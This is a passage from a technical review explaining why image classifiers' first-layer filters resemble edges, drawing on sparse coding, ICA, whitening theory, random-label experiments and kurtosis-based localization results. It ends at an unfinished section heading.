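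Overcomplete dictionaries have more elements than the patch has dimensions, so many different sets of coefficients can produce the same patch, and the penalty determines which set is used. Olshausen and Field (1997) explain in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that the code uses only the elements needed for a given patch, so a coefficient is no longer a purely linear function of the pixels. Lewicki and Olshausen compared a complete dictionary with one twice as large on 12 × 12 pixel patches. Nearly all the elements in both were Gabor-like, and the larger dictionary mainly sampled positions, orientations and scales more finely.

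New shapes appear in much larger dictionaries. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) describes highly overcomplete dictionaries whose elements include centre-surround spots, corners, curves and crosses. Dictionaries this large have room for elements that represent common combinations of edges, and using one of these can make the code sparser than using several separate edge elements.

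**Convolution.** A dictionary trained on separate patches needs a different element for every position at which an edge might occur. Convolutional sparse coding instead uses each element at all positions, much as a convolutional network does with its filters. The reconstruction becomes

Î = Σ_k φ_k ∗ z_k,

where ∗ denotes convolution and z_k is a sparse map showing where, and how strongly, the image uses element k. Even a small dictionary is then highly overcomplete for the image as a whole, and it need not store shifted copies of the same edge. Wu and colleagues trained such dictionaries on a million patches of 25 × 25 pixels, with 16 to 256 elements of 9 × 9 pixels. They obtained a variety of complex shapes, but beyond a certain size the dictionaries became more redundant instead of more diverse.

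These results make a network's features harder to predict. The early layers of image classifiers are convolutional, so convolutional sparse coding might seem the natural comparison, and it predicts corners and curves in the first set of elements. The edges in the 1996 dictionary depended partly on using separate patches and a modest number of elements.

### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have tested these predictions mainly on simple cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. Simple cells respond roughly linearly to light, and most have striped receptive fields. Olshausen and Field's elements had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 octaves for simple cells. The elements were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

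Van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared the distributions of filter properties with published measurements of cells in macaque monkeys. They found no significant difference in frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length or aspect ratio. This test was lenient, since they treated the variation between sets of photographs as uncertainty in the prediction and rescaled the filter lengths to fit the cells. The filters clearly did not match the cells in preferred spatial frequency. The cells covered a wide range, while nearly all the filters were close to the finest scale that the pixel grid allowed. A preliminary analysis of video gave many filters for coarser patterns, so the researchers suggested that a model should include time.

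A more detailed comparison also found problems with the shapes. In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) mapped 70 macaque simple cells by showing rapid sequences of gratings and correlating them with each cell's nerve impulses. He fitted a Gabor function to every receptive field and divided the width and length of its envelope by the spacing of its stripes. These ratios don't depend on the receptive field's size, so they avoid the problem of preferred frequency. They are small for a round blob and large for a field with many elongated stripes.

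Ringach then applied the same analysis to ICA filters from van Hateren's group and sparse coding predictions from Olshausen. Both sets had more stripes per receptive field than the real cells, and neither included the blob-like, broadly orientation-tuned receptive fields common in monkey V1.

Revised models have since produced the missing shapes. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer reproduced the full range with a version of sparse coding that limits the number of active units. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) did so with a network of spiking neurons in which each connection changes using only information available to it. The failures Ringach found therefore apply to particular models, not to sparse coding in general. However, the later models are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been,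 because their designers already knew which shapes to account for.

Some evidence also supports the corners and curves found in convolutional dictionaries. Wu and colleagues used responses from two macaques to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, including 1,600 bars and gratings and many more complex shapes such as corners, curves and crosses. They predicted each neuron's response with small convolutional networks whose first-layer filters were fixed. Filters from a convolutional sparse dictionary gave much better predictions than Gabor filters, especially for neurons that earlier work had identified as selective for complex patterns. The two sets of filters covered similar frequencies, so frequency coverage probably doesn't explain the difference. But the result shows only that these filters are useful building blocks for predicting a neuron's response, and the neuron's own receptive field may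 have a different shape.

Experiments that change what an animal sees test more directly whether image statistics determine the features. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse coding models on images altered to match six kinds of abnormal visual experience during rearing. In every case, the models reproduced the changes that experimenters had seen in the animals' receptive fields. All three did about equally well, so the results support what the models have in common but do not favour any one of them.

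Activity in the V1 of ferrets becomes less sparse as the animals mature, which seemed to contradict sparse coding theory. However, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) showed in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that activity in some sparse coding models also becomes less sparse during training. The ferret data therefore do not rule out sparse coding, although they do count against models in which sparseness must rise.

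Sparse coding can also account for some nonlinear behaviour. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) used a single sparse coding model to reproduce many ways that stimuli outside a cell's receptive field alter its response. Other researchers have tried to obtain more complex features by stacking sparse coding layers or grouping independent components into subspaces.

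### Numerical solutions and uniqueness theorems

No known formula gives the sparse dictionary of natural images. Bell and Sejnowski point out that an ICA solution, unlike principal components or symmetric whitening, cannot be calculated from the covariance matrix unless the data are Gaussian. The objective of sparse coding is explicit, but finding out what the dictionary elements look like requires running the optimisation on a collection of photographs.

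The optimisation could also end at different dictionaries from different starting points, because the objective is not jointly convex in the dictionary and coefficients. In practice, Bell and Sejnowski obtained qualitatively similar filters from several random starts. This is good evidence that the type of feature is stable, but it doesn't show that there is only one best dictionary.

Identifiability theorems state when the data determine the dictionary. Pierre Comon gave the conditions for ICA in 1994. Any linear transformation that makes the outputs independent recovers the sources, apart from their order and scale, if there are as many independent sources as measurements, the mixing matrix is invertible, and at most one source is Gaussian. The example of the two turned sources is a simple case of this result.

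Overcomplete dictionaries need a different argument, because many sets of coefficients can produce the same patch. Suppose a patch had two different descriptions, each using at most K elements. Subtracting them would give a combination of at most 2K elements that adds up to zero. If every set of 2K elements is linearly independent, this is impossible, so the patch has only one description with K or fewer elements. This argument assumes the dictionary is known. Showing that the dictionary itself is unique also requires patches that use enough different combinations of elements, as in the theorem by Peng and colleagues on features in activation space.

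Photographs do not satisfy these conditions exactly. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf note that the outputs of ICA on natural images are not completely independent. They also found differences between sets of photographs, which suggested to them that a large collection of images needs more components than a patch has dimensions. That would violate the assumptions of the ICA theorem. Even when a theorem applies, it does not guarantee that the elements will be edges or that gradient descent will find them.

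The theorems also concern data that are sums of a few elements, or objectives that reward describing data that way. AlexNet's training minimised classification error, with no reconstruction term and no penalty on its activations. The resemblance between its striped filters and a sparse dictionary therefore needs a separate explanation.

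## What training on a classification task does to first-layer filters

Chowers and Weiss found that trained image classifiers partly whiten their inputs, even though the training objective rewards correct category names and has no term for decorrelation. They also derived a formula, based mainly on the statistics of image patches, for how strongly the first layer responds to each spatial frequency.

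### The energy profile of trained classifiers

In symbols, the energy profile of the filters w₁ to w_K over the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on is the list of numbers e_i, where

e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)².

Randomly initialized filters have a nearly flat frequency profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low for both the broadest gradients and the finest detail.

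The profile is about as stable across different numbers of filters as across random starts, with correlations of 0.98 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA (celebrity portraits). Changing the architecture matters a little more. Profiles from VGG11 and ResNet18, two quite different classifier designs, correlated at 0.87, 0.80 and 0.92 on the same three datasets. The trained profiles had almost no correlation with the starting ones, so training changes the filters a lot, yet it ends near the same profile each time.

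### Frozen filters and random labels

When the first layer was frozen with random filters, shallow VGG networks did worse, but deep ones did almost as well as with learned filters. Minimizing training loss would therefore not favor the peaked profile in a deep network. This counts against the explanation that the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies because they work best for recognition, given that lighting affects broad gradients and fine detail is often noisy.

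The small patches made this test easier to pass. Sixty-four random filters almost certainly span all 27 dimensions of a 3 × 3 colour patch, so they lose no information before the nonlinearity. AlexNet's filters span only part of the space of its larger patches, so freezing them at random weights could hurt performance more.

Chowers and Weiss also trained networks on random labels. Each image received its category by chance, so the network could only memorise the labels. The profiles still correlated with those from true labels at 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA. Together with the frozen-filter result, this shows that networks do not acquire the profile because recognising objects requires it.

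A whitening first layer can still speed up training. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) calculated one from the covariance of 2 × 2 patches and kept its weights fixed. The layer had 12 filters, one for each principal component, scaled to give outputs of equal variance, and 12 more with the opposite signs, so that no information was lost at the nonlinearity. With this layer, the network reached 94% accuracy in 21 passes through the training images instead of 45.

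### Deriving the profile from a linear network

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a convolutional network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The network averages each filter's responses over the image and adds up the averages, so its output is s · p̄, where s is the sum of the filters and p̄ is the average patch of the image. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and a numerical label y.

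Because the output depends only on the sum of the filters, the gradient is the same for every filter. It is proportional to As − b, where A is the average of p̄p̄ᵀ over the training images and b is the average of yp̄. With η as the step size and constant factors absorbed into it, each step of gradient descent changes s to

s − η(As − b).

Now write λ_i² for the variance of the patches along component i (this λ has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty). If different patches of an image are uncorrelated, A has the same eigenvectors as the patch covariance, with eigenvalues proportional to λ_i². Each component then evolves separately:

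s_i(t + 1) = (1 − ηλ_i²) s_i(t) + ηb_i.

Starting from zero, t steps give a geometric series, whose sum is

s_i(t) = b_i [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i².

The remaining unknown is b_i, which measures how the labels vary with component i. Chowers and Weiss assume that there is no real correlation between the two. A finite set of images still contains small chance correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λ_i. Substituting this for b_i gives the formula for the profile:

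e_i ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i.

The formula also assumes that the starting filters have mean zero and are small, because whatever remains of them adds to the profile. The table gives the formula's values for three components, with η = 0.1.

| Steps | λ² = 4 | λ² = 1 | λ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.3 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 |

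After one step, the profile is proportional to each component's variance λ, so the strongest component dominates. After ten steps, the strongest component has stopped growing, the weakest has barely started to grow, and the peak is in the middle. In the limit, the profile is proportional to 1/λ, which is whitening. For small steps, the peak is near the component whose variance is 1.26/(ηt), so it moves towards finer detail as training continues.

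The whitening comes from fitting chance correlations. These are equally strong on average for every component, but a component that varies less needs a larger weight to fit them. Such components also take longer to learn, so stopping training early leaves them out. In Atick's model of the retina, noise similarly limited the whitening of fine detail.

As the number of patches grows, the spread in the size of b_i shrinks only as fast as its average, so with a single output the values still scatter by about three quarters of that average. The proof's assumption that the size is practically certain once there are enough patches is therefore slightly too strong. Its formula is better read as an average over possible sets of random labels. This does not affect the agreement between different random starts, because they share the same b.

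### How well the formula fits real networks

Real classifiers have many layers, nonlinearities and a different loss. Chowers and Weiss compared these classifiers' profiles with the formula, keeping η fixed and choosing the number of steps t that fitted best. The correlation was 0.90 on ImageNet (averaged over five models), 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for classifiers trained to separate just two CIFAR-10 categories, such as dogs and cats, but about 0.1 for random starting filters. The formula matches real networks about as well as VGG11 and ResNet18 match each other.

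However, t is a free parameter, so the data and the formula predict a family of curves, and fitting t selects one. The fitted value largely determines where the peak falls, but it need not equal the number of steps the real network took. Predicting t in advance from the training settings would be a stricter test.

Another check, which needs no fitting, is to measure how correlated values are 10 pixels apart. The correlation is above 0.5 for the original colour values. Random filters leave it almost unchanged, while trained filters reduce it to around 0.2. Perfect whitening would reduce it to zero. The result supports the claim of partial whitening but also shows that one assumption of the derivation is false, since nearby patches of a photograph are clearly correlated.

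The assumption about labels is harder to judge. Chowers and Weiss measured correlations close to zero between categories and components on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet categories. But with 50,000 training images, chance correlations are only about 0.004, so a real correlation could be larger than chance and too small to see on a plot. The similar profiles from true and random labels are stronger evidence that the categories matter little.

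In one of two more direct tests of the explanation, Chowers and Weiss made the labels depend on a chosen component. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy their patches had in that component and divided them into ten equal groups, which became the new categories. When they used the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles from these labels and those from random labels fell to around zero. So labels can change the first layer when they depend strongly on a simple property of the patches. Strictly, this result goes beyond the linear theory, because a linear network could not use a label that depends on the square of a component but is uncorrelated with the component itself.

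In the other intervention, they kept the labels the same and multiplied one component of every patch by a constant α, which changes its variance from λ² to α²λ². The formula's curve, recomputed with the new variance, still matched the trained networks. This is good evidence that patch statistics influence the profile, since changing one statistic changed the networks as predicted.

### A more general result for random labels

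*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the labels are random, the covariance matrix of the trained first-layer filters, averaged over training runs, has the same principal components as the data. The theorem applies to nonlinear networks of any depth, and assumes Gaussian inputs and starting weights with no preferred direction.

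The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of component i in every input leaves a Gaussian distribution centred on zero unchanged, as well as the distribution of starting weights, and random labels don't depend on the input. The trained filters must therefore have the same distribution after the reversal. But the reversal changes the sign of (w · u_i)(w · u_j) for any other component j, so the average of this product must equal its own negative. The average is therefore zero, and the components of the filters are uncorrelated.

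Only the variance of the filters along each component is still unknown. When the filters average zero, that variance is the square of the energy profile. Maennel and colleagues measured it as a function of the variance of the data, using artificial Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-10. As the data variance increased, the filter variance generally rose and then fell, with both true and random labels. They suggested that larger components learn faster, but that training limits the very largest because they would otherwise mask the rest. They left open whether a formula could describe the curve. Chowers and Weiss later gave one, but had to assume a linear network.

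Maennel and colleagues also tested how much of the first layer's learning this covariance captures. They trained a small network on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on different images. The first round of training made the second faster, even after they rescaled the weights to their original size. New filters drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance gave the same speed-up within measurement error, so the speed-up did not depend on the shapes of the individual filters.

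The same idea gives useful starting weights for deeper layers. Maennel and colleagues set the filters of each layer from the principal components of the previous layer's outputs, using an assumed curve for the variances. After 100 training steps on true labels, a network that started from ordinary random weights had a test accuracy of 31%. With one, two and three calculated layers, the accuracy was 33%, 37% and 40%. By 1,000 steps the advantage had shrunk to at most three percentage points. These results don't show that training would end with the calculated features.

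### Why the profile does not determine the filters

Edge filters and rotated mixtures of them have the same energy profile, so the profile does not determine the filters' shapes. The linear network is an extreme example because every filter receives the same updates. If the starting weights are small, all the filters become nearly identical. The sign of each wave in this shared filter depends on a chance correlation, so the waves would not line up to form an edge. The model can therefore produce the right profile with filters that look nothing like AlexNet's.

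The linear derivation leaves out the nonlinearity, which makes the updates differ between filters in a real network. A unit that sets negative responses to zero learns only from the patches that activate it, and different filters respond to different patches.

Maennel and colleagues also found a pattern across a population of filters that was not obvious in the individual filters. They collected the first-layer filters of 70 networks trained on random labels and calculated the principal components of the whole collection. These components looked like the principal components of image patches, or like sums of two of them.

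Gradient descent can find edge filters if the objective uses non-Gaussian structure. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) obtained Gabor filters from 100,000 ImageNet patches by running independent component analysis with stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks. This result does not show whether a classification loss uses the same structure.

### How a narrow layer changes the filters

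The architecture can also determine whether a classifier's early filters are oriented. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained networks on grey CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of feature maps in the second layer. The other convolutional layers each had 32 maps, and all the filters were 9 × 9. They found each unit's preferred pattern by calculating the gradient of its activation at a blank image.

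With 32 maps in the second layer, most of its units preferred oriented patterns. With four, two or one maps, the second layer became centre-surround, and oriented patterns appeared in the third. The first layer had no clear structure in either case, so these results concern only the second and third layers.

Lindsey and colleagues measured orientation selectivity by dividing a unit's response to a bar at its preferred angle by its response to a perpendicular bar. In the network with one map, the average ratio was 1.56 in the narrow layer and 3.05 in the next. Random noise patterns gave 1.97, so the narrow layer was less selective than chance.

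A likely reason is that a single map has to carry information about edges at every angle. A round filter treats all orientations alike, whereas an oriented filter would lose most of the information about edges at right angles to its preferred orientation. When the next layer has 32 maps, it can use separate filters for different orientations. Lindsey and colleagues found that the oriented units in that layer mostly combined the outputs of centre-surround units lying along a line.

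The number of neurons mattered more than the number of filter types. Centre-surround patterns still appeared when the filters in the narrow layer could differ from place to place. They fell into two groups, one responding to light centres and the other to dark centres. Without a narrow layer, adding noise to the images and a penalty on activations did not produce these patterns, and the filters stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to do its task.

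The narrow layer's responses also depended on how many layers followed it. They were more linear and kept more information about the image when there were more later layers, while with fewer the narrow layer discarded more information but did more to separate the object categories. So an early layer's features can depend on the capacity of the layers after it, even when the data and the objective stay the same.

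### Tests since 2025

Researchers have recently looked at other training signals and at vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into separate patches and applies a set of learned filters to each, so its first layer also has an energy profile.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) compares first-layer filters in ResNet-34 classifiers. One network learned only from the category probabilities produced by a teacher network that used data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The first network's filters were much smoother than usual. When training also used ordinary category labels, the filters stayed close to those of a standard classifier. A different training signal can therefore change the first layer, even for a classification task.

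The evidence for vision transformers is less direct. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) shows first-layer filters from two training methods. The filters from DINOv2, which uses no labels, contain more high-frequency patterns than those from DeiT III, which uses category labels and produces clearer patterns. *ResVision* (2026) reports that the first layer of a model for images and text has an effective rank of about 242 out of 768, so its weights are concentrated in a limited number of directions. Neither paper compares the filters with the formula.

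Image generation provides a more direct comparison. In *What kills v-prediction?*, Luo, Huang and Yao (2026) trained transformers to turn noise into images, using 16 × 16 patches with 768 dimensions. One version predicted the clean image from a noisy one, and the other predicted the difference between the noise and the clean image. The clean-image version concentrated its first layer's energy in the first 280 principal components, while the other kept a broader spectrum. Both versions used the same data and architecture, so the difference came from the objective.

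The denoising result shows that patch statistics alone cannot predict the first layer for every objective. It does not contradict Chowers and Weiss, because their formula assumes labels uncorrelated with the patches, and the target in denoising is closely related to the input.

Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, predicted the shapes of individual filters. Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. Torralba and Weiss analysed a network that has one layer of filters, squares their responses, averages them over the image and combines the averages linearly.

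Shifting an image changes the phase at each frequency but not the power, so outputs that measure power are the same for the original and shifted images. In images with translation-invariant statistics, the powers at different frequencies are also nearly independent. Dividing each power by its expected value therefore spreads the outputs evenly, which the objective rewards. Torralba and Weiss proved that, for a range of simple alterations, sine-wave filters can reach the lowest possible loss for this architecture, although other solutions may do equally well.

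Torralba and Weiss then trained such networks with 256 filters of 11 × 11 pixels on photographs and artificial images. For most of the simple alterations they tried, the filters became sine waves or sums of a few sine waves. On colour photographs, each filter used only one of three uncorrelated channels, which were roughly grey, red-green and blue-yellow. But sine waves fill the whole patch, unlike the local stripes in AlexNet. The filters became much more local when Torralba and Weiss switched to a standard set of stronger alterations, which included crops of varying size and shape and nonlinear changes of colour. They suggest that local filters respond more similarly to the two versions of an image under these alterations, but they do not derive this from their theory.

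## Why learned filters become local without a sparsity objective

Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters are local, meaning that they fade towards the edge of the patch they cover. Sparse coding produces local elements because it penalises using many coefficients to represent a patch. A classifier's objective has no such penalty, and the energy-profile formula does not determine whether filters are local. Ordinary gradient descent may make filters local by itself when the neurons are nonlinear and the images are non-Gaussian.

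Fully connected layers are better than convolutional layers for testing whether training makes filters local. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives input from every pixel, so any locality in its weights must come from training. A convolutional layer's architecture already confines each filter to a small patch.

### Images with sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on artificial images of 28 × 28 pixels. To make an image, they drew a smooth pattern z from a translation-invariant Gaussian distribution and passed each pixel through an S-shaped function, erf, which levels off at −1 and 1:

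x = erf(gz/√2) / Z(g).

Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1, and the gain g controls sharpness. When g is small, the function is nearly linear and the image stays close to Gaussian. When g is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, so the image has light and dark regions with sharp borders. The task was to classify images by correlation length, which was 2.8 pixels in one category and 5.6 in the other.

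To measure how local a neuron's weights are, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

IPR(w) = Σ_i w_i⁴ / (Σ_i w_i²)².

It equals 1 if a single pixel has all the weight, 0.1 if ten pixels share it equally, and about 0.001 if all 784 do.

The network classified more than 98% of new images correctly. About half of its neurons developed large weights in only one small region, and these neurons detected the longer correlations. The others detected the shorter correlations, and their weights became sums of a few high-frequency waves that filled the image.

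As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt sampled images for each category from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the original images. The network did only slightly worse on these, but none of its neurons became local, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training. The two sets of images differed only in their higher-order statistics, so the higher-order statistics of the original images must have caused neurons to become local.

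The local neurons also spread out to cover the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, their weights closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. The fully connected network had thus learned part of the structure that convolution normally builds in.

Ingrosso and Goldt then simplified the problem to one neuron and split its average weight change into two terms. One depends on the covariance and the other on the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the correlations among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not explain. This cumulant is zero for Gaussian data. When they removed the cumulant term, the weights did not become local at any gain.

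### The learning equation for one neuron

The fourth-order cumulant has an entry for every set of four pixels, so it is hard to interpret. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant found a simpler description in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025). They analysed a neuron with weights w that receives an image x and outputs w · x when this is positive and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between the output and a label, which is 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for the rest. They assumed that the image statistics are the same at every position, that distant pixels are nearly independent, and that an image and its negative are equally likely.

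The neuron learns only from images that activate it. The main step in the derivation is therefore to find the probability that the neuron is active when pixel i has a given value. Early in training many pixels contribute to w · x, so with pixel i held fixed, the sum is approximately Gaussian. Earlier theories treated the sum as Gaussian without fixing a pixel first, and this hid the effect of the higher-order statistics. The resulting equation is

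(2/τ) dw/dt = φ( Σ₁w / √(w · Σ₁w) ) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where φ(a) = E[ X erf( Xa / √(2(1 − a²)) ) ].

Here τ is the learning rate, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two categories, and X is the value of a single pixel in the category labelled 1. The function φ acts on each entry of the vector separately. If pixels have variance 1, entry i of that vector is the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's total input w · x. The first term therefore increases the weights of pixels that vary with the neuron's total input, and the second keeps the weights from growing without limit.

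Whether the weights become local depends on the shape of φ. The table gives φ for three distributions of pixel values, each with variance 1. The last is the sparse source from the earlier example of rotational ambiguity.

| Pixel values | Kurtosis | φ(0.2) | φ(0.5) | φ(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | −2 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0 in 90% of cases, otherwise ±√10 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

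For Gaussian pixels φ is exactly linear, so a pixel with four times the correlation gets four times the push. Every wave then grows or shrinks without changing shape, and the neuron learns a wave-shaped filter. For two-valued pixels, four times the correlation gives about five times the push, so a region that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, the result is a smooth bump. For the sparse pixels, four times the correlation gives only twice the push, which holds back the leading region.

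For small a, φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a − κa³/6), where κ is the kurtosis of the pixel values. Lufkin and colleagues therefore claim that sufficiently negative kurtosis makes the weights local and sufficiently positive kurtosis prevents it. They could not solve the equation exactly, so they did not prove this rule, and it becomes unreliable when the kurtosis is near zero.

### Tests of the kurtosis rule

Simulations support the rule. Lufkin and colleagues trained single neurons on two families of artificial data with adjustable kurtosis, using 30 random starts for each setting. The IPR was close to 1 when the kurtosis was clearly negative and nearly zero when it was positive. The starting weights had almost no effect on the IPR, but they determined where the bump formed. On two-valued data, the equation predicted the exact position of the peak in 26 of 28 runs.

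Data can also be strongly non-Gaussian without producing local weights. Lufkin and colleagues proved, under a mild condition on the covariances, that the neuron learns a sine wave whenever the data have an elliptical distribution, meaning one whose surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. When they tested a Student t-distribution with tails so heavy that its kurtosis is infinite, the learned weights still fitted a sine wave to within about 10%.

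The rule also mostly held for networks with ten hidden neurons and fixed output weights. These networks learned sharply local weights on data with a kurtosis of −0.93 and broad waves on data with a kurtosis of 3.28. When the output weights could also change, the results were less uniform, and some neurons learned waves even on data with negative kurtosis.

### Correlations first, edges later

Weights become local only after some training. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, a theory that treated the neurons' inputs as Gaussian predicted the network's error correctly until the weights began to localise, but not afterwards.

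Ordinary image classifiers learn in the same order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) replaced the images in each CIFAR-10 category with samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. A ResNet18 trained on these blurry samples recognised real CIFAR-10 images as well as one trained on the real images, but only for about the first 50 training steps. With more realistic artificial images, which also captured some higher-order statistics, the match lasted for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on the image generator. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order in networks trained to remove noise.

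*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates pairwise from higher-order correlations by writing an image as a sum of waves. Each wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. If the image statistics are translation-invariant, the amplitudes determine all the pairwise correlations, and the phases affect only the higher-order ones. Edges therefore depend on the phases.

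A small fully connected network was trained to distinguish photographs of cotton from those of lace, then tested on images that combined the amplitudes of one material with the phases of the other. Early in training, the network classified these hybrids by their amplitudes about as well as it classified the originals. Later its performance on the hybrids fell, which shows that it had started to use the phases.

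Learning from phases alone can take a very large number of examples. Ricci and colleagues proved this for artificial data with N pixels and a flat power spectrum, in which the two categories differ only in the phase of one wave. A single neuron trained on a new example at each step learns nothing useful from far fewer than N³ examples, and succeeds with somewhat more than N³. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million, although the theorem only establishes how the required number grows with N, not its exact value.

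The difficulty is at the start of training, when the random weights have an overlap of only about 1/√N with the informative wave. Because the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, the signal is only about 1/N², and the loss is almost flat.

Photographs have much more power at low frequencies, which can help the neuron learn. If the informative wave has variance λ, the signal is multiplied by λ². When λ grows like √N, the signal rises to about 1/N, and the number of examples needed for a first useful overlap should grow only slightly faster than N. Ricci and colleagues state this as a conjecture because they did not calculate one of the noise terms. In a simulation with 300 dimensions, the neuron first picked up all the strong waves, then dropped those that did not help with the task.

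They also tested the effect on the textures, on ImageNet images sorted into ten broad categories, and on CIFAR-100. Giving every wave in every image the same amplitude delayed learning. Learning started sooner when the categories shared a natural spectrum, with amplitude falling as frequency rises, even though the amplitudes again did not indicate the category. Jordan's finding that a whitening layer speeds up training need not contradict this, because that layer whitened only patches of 2 × 2 pixels and kept the differences between images that are lost when all amplitudes are equal.

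These experiments measured the loss, not the shapes of the filters. In the theory, the informative direction is a wave that fills the image. The theory can therefore help explain why networks learn about edges in a reasonable time, but not why their filters are local.

### Evidence from photographs

Fully connected networks trained on photographs often do not develop local weights. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) found that first-layer weights stayed largely unstructured even after training on all of ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. With random alterations to the training images as well, the weights became local, and more so with more images. But the contrastive networks that Torralba and Weiss trained on photographs learned sine waves under most simple alterations, so non-Gaussian images are not enough to produce local filters for every objective and architecture.

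Pruning can also produce local weights. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They then deleted the smallest 30% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights were left, and many neurons were connected to one small region of the image. When the networks were trained on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance, the surviving connections were scattered. This extends Ingrosso and Goldt's control to photographs, though only for pruned networks.

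The kurtosis rule less clearly explains the filters learned from photographs. The kurtosis of the neurons' total inputs fell below zero as the weights became local in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, but it was above zero in Redman and colleagues' pruned networks. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* reports that kurtosis rose in three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with a sharp increase between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as the Gabor filters formed.

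The rule concerns the values of single pixels, not the total input to a neuron, so these measurements do not refute it. The elliptical data show how different the two can be. But Bell and Sejnowski's symmetrically whitened patches, whose values are close to whitened pixels, had positive kurtosis, and the rule predicts waves for such data. Classifiers usually receive unwhitened pixels, which may behave differently. Lufkin and colleagues did not test their theory on photographs.

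### Comparison with sparse coding

Neither sparse coding nor the single-neuron theory produces local filters from Gaussian data, because both depend on non-Gaussian structure. The sparse coding objective explicitly favors certain directions, so the resulting filters can be described as an optimum. In the single-neuron theory, this preference comes from how a nonlinear neuron's weights change as it learns to classify.

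The two accounts can therefore predict different filters for the same data. Lufkin and colleagues ran independent component analysis on artificial data with a kurtosis of 7.66 and obtained local filters, whereas their theory predicts that a neuron trained on the same data would learn waves. Independent component analysis searches for any departure from a Gaussian distribution, regardless of the sign of the kurtosis. Redman and colleagues found that, even on photographs, the regions left by pruning differed in detail from the independent components, so a classifier's filters may resemble a sparse dictionary without being one.

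No position is special in translation-invariant data, so the position of a neuron's filter depends on the neuron's starting weights. The single-neuron theory can usually predict the position from those weights, but it does not explain why the filters of many neurons together cover the image evenly. Ingrosso and Goldt noted that neurons' weights effectively repel one another, which may be part of the reason, but they did not derive the spacing.

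Filter size is partly predictable. In Ingrosso and Goldt's simplified model, the width of the bump grew with the correlation length of the images and closely followed the width of the main component of the fourth-order cumulant. But their images had only one correlation length per category, whereas photographs contain structure at many scales. The theory has not yet explained the range of filter sizes that networks learn from photographs.

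Lufkin and colleagues' analysis does not explain why filters become oriented. They derived their equation for a single row of pixels, where orientation has no meaning, and they did not observe oriented filters in their simulations either. The neurons also did not usually develop the alternating light and dark stripes of a Gabor function. Neighbouring regions of opposite sign appeared when they first passed the data through a centre-surround filter, but they could not analyse this case. According to *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, finding a model of artificial images that yields both local and oriented filters is an open challenge.

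## Predicting the features of supervised networks layer by layer

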